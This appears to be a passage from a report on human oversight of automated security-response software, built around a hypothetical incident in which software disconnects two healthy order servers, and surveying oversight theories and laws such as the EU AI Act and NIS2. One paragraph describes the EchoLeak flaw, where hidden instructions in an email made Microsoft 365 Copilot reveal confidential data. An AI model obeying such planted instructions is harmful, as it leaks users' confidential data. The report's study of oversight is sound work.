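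For a full investigation, the researchers would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and permission to run the models in similar situations and search the training data. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

The six-day inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this, and it took place only because OpenAI agreed to it. Unlike NTSB investigators, researchers who need a company's permission for their next investigation have a reason to be lenient in the current one, even if they never consciously act on it.

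Companies have reasons to keep incident records and reviews secret. A full record of an attack can contain working exploits and passwords, and a public account of how defence software chooses its targets would help the next attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) raises unresolved questions about legal discovery, the process that lets each side in a lawsuit demand documents from the other. A company that expects to be sued may prefer not to write a frank review.

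Too much secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether a fix works. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't explain why the model followed the instructions. To assess the fix, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change to the defences. Microsoft could show these to an investigator under a confidentiality agreement.

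A company that buys its defence software faces the same obstacle on a smaller scale, because the vendor holds the model and perhaps the logs. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain it. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, since a vendor whose software has just taken a customer's order system offline has less reason to share its records.

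## What makes oversight meaningful, and what the law requires

An outside investigator could establish that software disconnected two healthy servers at 02:14 and still be unable to say whether anyone had overseen it properly, because policies seldom define what counts as oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. None of those that demand "meaningful" oversight defines the term. They agree that rubber-stamping a machine's decision isn't enough, but they don't say what would be.

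### Approving each consequential action

The strictest view comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes O'Connell and Asaro's position that a person must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. The best argument for this is that nobody writing a rule can foresee every case, and a person who looks at the actual case may notice what is different about it. Green reports the same concern in public administration, where people expect a judge or social worker to respond to individual circumstances. At 02:14, someone who knew that the company takes orders all night could have approved 38 disconnections and refused two.

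Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult. The company would have lost its backups by waiting for approval at 02:14, and nobody has time to approve all 600 actions in a day. Requiring approval first is defensible only for a short list of actions, such as isolating an order server.

Software could also refer cases to a person when the evidence is ambiguous. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique in which software produces a set of possible answers that has at least a stated probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. In some tasks, people working with the software made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from that set. For a laptop running the attacker's program, the set might contain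 only "infected". For an order server with one odd login, it might contain both "infected" and "healthy", and the software would page someone.

This guarantee normally depends on new cases resembling old ones, which an attacker can prevent. The technique also doesn't account for the harm caused by a disconnection.

### Setting the rules and reviewing the results

Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss, thinks that nobody needs to take part in the attack itself, because commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, the fault is clearly theirs. A company's standing authority works the same way, and it is the only kind of human control available before a nine-second response.

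Limits may also lead organisations to use automation more. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders who can't set bounds on an autonomous system won't be confident enough to use it in a fight. A company that trusts its cap on disconnections may likewise let software act at night without the approval the company would otherwise require.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control something without being close to it in time or space, but they doubt that following a procedure ensures that the people in charge understand what they are authorising. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy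 could take control of it. A manager approving a playbook has an easier job, but still has to work out which systems it could affect on a network that may change every week.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people need to steer AI agents beforehand, monitor them during the work and audit them afterwards, and that each practice has limits. Nobody can monitor a response that is over in nine seconds, so the company has to rely on steering and audits. Steering prevents the mistakes that somebody foresaw, but any other kind of mistake has to happen once before an audit can find it.

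### Approval in name only

In May 2026, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that many humans in the loop aren't really deciding anything. There is little point in having the software if reviewers redo its work, but reviewers who don't redo it add little. Keeping them anyway may slow an organisation's response without making it safer.

The essay's best example comes from ProPublica, which reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To comply with Pentagon restrictions on foreign access, Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to carry out the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes. More time wouldn't have helped them much, so a SOC can't assume that slowing its software down will make its reviewers effective.

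*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that when people are only on the loop, automation bias and short decision times turn their supervision of military systems into rubber-stamping.

Green has more evidence, mostly from government. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So giving people the power to override a system doesn't guarantee better decisions, even if they use it.

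Green's second objection is that having a human involved makes a bad algorithm look safe to adopt. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to use the scores if the scores may only inform sentences they would have reached anyway.

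The dilemma in the Cipher Brief essay is too simple, because checking a decision can take much less work than making it. A reviewer with an up-to-date inventory could find out in about a minute whether any of the 40 machines process orders, without repeating the analysis of the attack. The essay acknowledges that reviewers catch obvious errors. Most of Green's examples involve predictions about people, where a reviewer can't look up the right answer. Even there, staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues consider the research on human oversight mixed.

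The essay cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, for its claim about speed. In that tracker, the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation fell below one day in 2026. The claim needs some care, because VulnCheck found much longer delays for most of the exploited flaws it counted.

The essay's practical advice holds despite these objections. An organisation should slow the software or narrow its task until a person can really review what it does, or else admit that the software decides and design its controls accordingly.

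### Control by the whole organisation

When software makes the decision, more of the responsibility falls on the people who built it, tested it and set its authority, according to the Cipher Brief essay. Green would write this into policy as "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't start using the algorithm until it had approval. Green also thinks that an agency that expects to override an algorithm often should fix it or stop using it.

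A company could adopt the first part of this. Before buying response software, the security manager would have to show that reviewers notice when the software disconnects something by mistake, perhaps by planting some mistakes in a trial. The board would then decide whether the results were good enough. Public review is harder to copy, because a published playbook would help attackers and a company doesn't answer to voters.

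The main danger of sharing control is that nobody feels responsible. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes levels of military autonomy. At the level where a system acts independently within defined missions, authority moves to the people who design and authorise it, and responsibility spreads across the system's whole life. After the 02:14 incident, the vendor could say that customers write their own playbooks, the manager that the head of operations had agreed to this one, and the auditor that nobody had asked about order servers, and all three statements might be true.

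### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They adapt both conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Even a system that gets the right result must also be disposed to act differently if the facts or the reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow, so it had learned to look for snow. It classified those pictures correctly but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

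For one of the order-processing servers, tracking requires roughly the following:

- If the server were infected, the software would disconnect it.
- If the server were healthy, the software would leave it connected.
- If the company had a stronger reason to keep the server online than to isolate it, the software would leave it connected.

The software probably passed the first test. It failed the second because it reacted to a login that the real administrator had made the afternoon before, much as the photograph program had reacted to snow. It couldn't pass the third because it had no record of what the server did. Even if the other 38 disconnections were correct, they don't prove that the software was responding to infection, just as the correctly labelled photographs didn't prove that the program recognised wolves.

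An organisation can also meet the condition by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The company could put its order servers on a part of the network where the response software has no permission to act, so the software wouldn't need to recognise them.

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. The security team may want to isolate anything suspicious while the sales department wants to keep taking orders, and somebody has to decide between them before the software can follow either. A system can also be under meaningful human control without being good, as when a weapon faithfully carries out a commander's unlawful attack.

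The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Approvals alone do not satisfy the condition, because the two kinds of understanding may belong to different people. For example, the vendor's engineers might know that their software treats a single login as a sign of infection but consider the playbook the customer's responsibility, while the manager who approved the playbook might accept responsibility for it but believe that it affects only a few laptops.

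The manager who reads the summary at 07:30 can't satisfy it for the nine seconds of the response, but may be responsible for an earlier choice. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive well when a crash happens but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Van den Hoven argues that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A manager who has accepted five-sentence summaries for months without asking whether they list interrupted services is partly to blame for not knowing about the servers. The vendor also has a duty to design the product so that a customer can find this out without unreasonable difficulty.

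### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues focus on the person instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the manager at 07:30 and to whoever wrote the standing authority, in this incident the person who approved the playbook in March.

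| Condition | Manager at 07:30 | Approver in March |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference | Can end the outage but can't recover the lost orders | Could have exempted the order servers |
| Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and what to do | No, because the summary omits the servers | Could have asked what the servers did, but expected the playbook to affect a few laptops |
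| Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out | Probably | Yes, with weeks to decide |
| Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests | Probably | Doubtful if the company rewards only stopped attacks |

The manager doesn't know enough to oversee the response effectively. A perfect summary would fix that, but the manager could then influence only the rest of the outage. The approver had far more power and plenty of time, so the best opportunity for effective oversight was in March, though the approver didn't use it well. If the manager and the approver are the same person, the company should have that person spend more time approving playbooks and less time reading summaries.

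According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. The summary the manager read didn't mention the servers, so the manager isn't responsible for the 644 orders lost before 07:36. If it had mentioned them and the manager had left them offline anyway, the manager would be responsible for the orders lost after that.

The conditions help to identify what is missing, such as when people have a stop button but no way of knowing when to press it. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, as power, and note that a button available for only a split second may not give real power either. They also warn that making people justify their decisions can backfire. If the manager has to file a report to reconnect a server but not to leave it offline, leaving it offline is the easier choice. *Design Considerations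 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, recommends making the overseer's work satisfying so that people are more likely to want to do it well.

The conditions would be hard to apply as a legal standard. They require "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient, because it depends on the setting. The conditions also describe only the overseer. A company could put an excellent overseer in charge of software that looks for snow, so it also needs to consider tracking.

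### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept causing problems. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

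In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. When the plane's angle was most extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace this type of sensor.

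In the 02:14 incident, the company could truthfully tell angry customers that its security manager had reviewed the response that morning. Many customers would conclude that the manager had allowed the outage. Green sees the same problem in government, where oversight policies shift blame to front-line staff from the leaders who chose the algorithm.

Some of the blame in Elish's cases was fair. She agrees that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She focuses on how the public distributes blame in such cases, mainly in the United States, and doesn't examine legal liability. Two famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

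Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that a company can protect its staff from unfair blame by finding out what the software did before making a public statement.

Sterz and colleagues think that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive, but this can help only if overseers have a real choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. A manager who is blamed despite having had no meaningful choice may resent the blame without learning from it.

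### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the law that deals most directly with human oversight, but its oversight duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" as setting a minimum standard for oversight. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action, but a stop button that nobody can press in time would fit poorly with that standard.

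Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents. The July 2026 version, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, still requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight.

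None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the new dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

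Even after December 2027, most automated security response will probably fall outside these duties. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Recital 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but doesn't create rules. The word "solely" also leaves some doubt, because software that blocks attackers and also shuts down an overheating pump might still count. A tool that evaluates employees' behaviour could be high-risk under the separate heading for employment.

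The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts some decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Locking an employee out for a night is probably not serious enough for the restriction to apply. If it were, Green's criticism would be relevant, because the law, read literally, exempts any decision with even nominal human involvement.

### Deadlines for reporting, and what no rule covers

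Other rules mostly concern what an organisation reports after an incident. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers many medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If NIS2 applied to the company and it became aware of a significant incident at 07:30 on a Tuesday, the early warning would be due by 07:30 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 07:30 on Friday.

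NIS2 also affects control in advance, because it requires senior management to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how it carries them out. Those measures could reasonably include a standing authority for software to act alone, but the directive doesn't say which actions that authority may cover.

In the United States, the SEC's 2023 rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must decide this without unreasonable delay. Lost orders worth $400,000 would be immaterial to most large companies.

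Both reporting duties depend on somebody recognising how serious an incident is, and the halted orders may make this one serious. If the summary mentions only a contained attack, the company may miss a reporting deadline because nobody realised it applied.

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But its January 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover a program that disconnects machines on a military network. The directive doesn't apply to private companies' networks either.

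| Rule | Control of the action | Records and reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | People must be able to override and stop high-risk systems | Logs and incident reports for high-risk systems |
| NIS2 | Senior management approves security measures in advance | Reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and a further month |
| SEC rule of 2023 | None | Disclosure four business days after a finding of materiality |
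| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over weapons, but not over cyberspace capabilities | Not aimed at incident reporting |
| NIST guidance of 2025 | Advice on containment | Advice on tracking and reporting incidents |

NIST's guidance is the only item in the table that directly addresses the choice made at 02:14. It allows automatic containment but recommends keeping a manual option, and it is generally voluntary for private companies.

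None of these rules would have required the company to get a person's approval before disconnecting an order server, to cap the number of disconnections, or to mention the servers in the manager's summary. Contract or negligence law might make the company pay for losses it caused, but only afterward. The company could write some of the missing duties into its contract with the vendor, for example by listing machines that the software may not disconnect and requiring a report within minutes of any action that interrupts a service.
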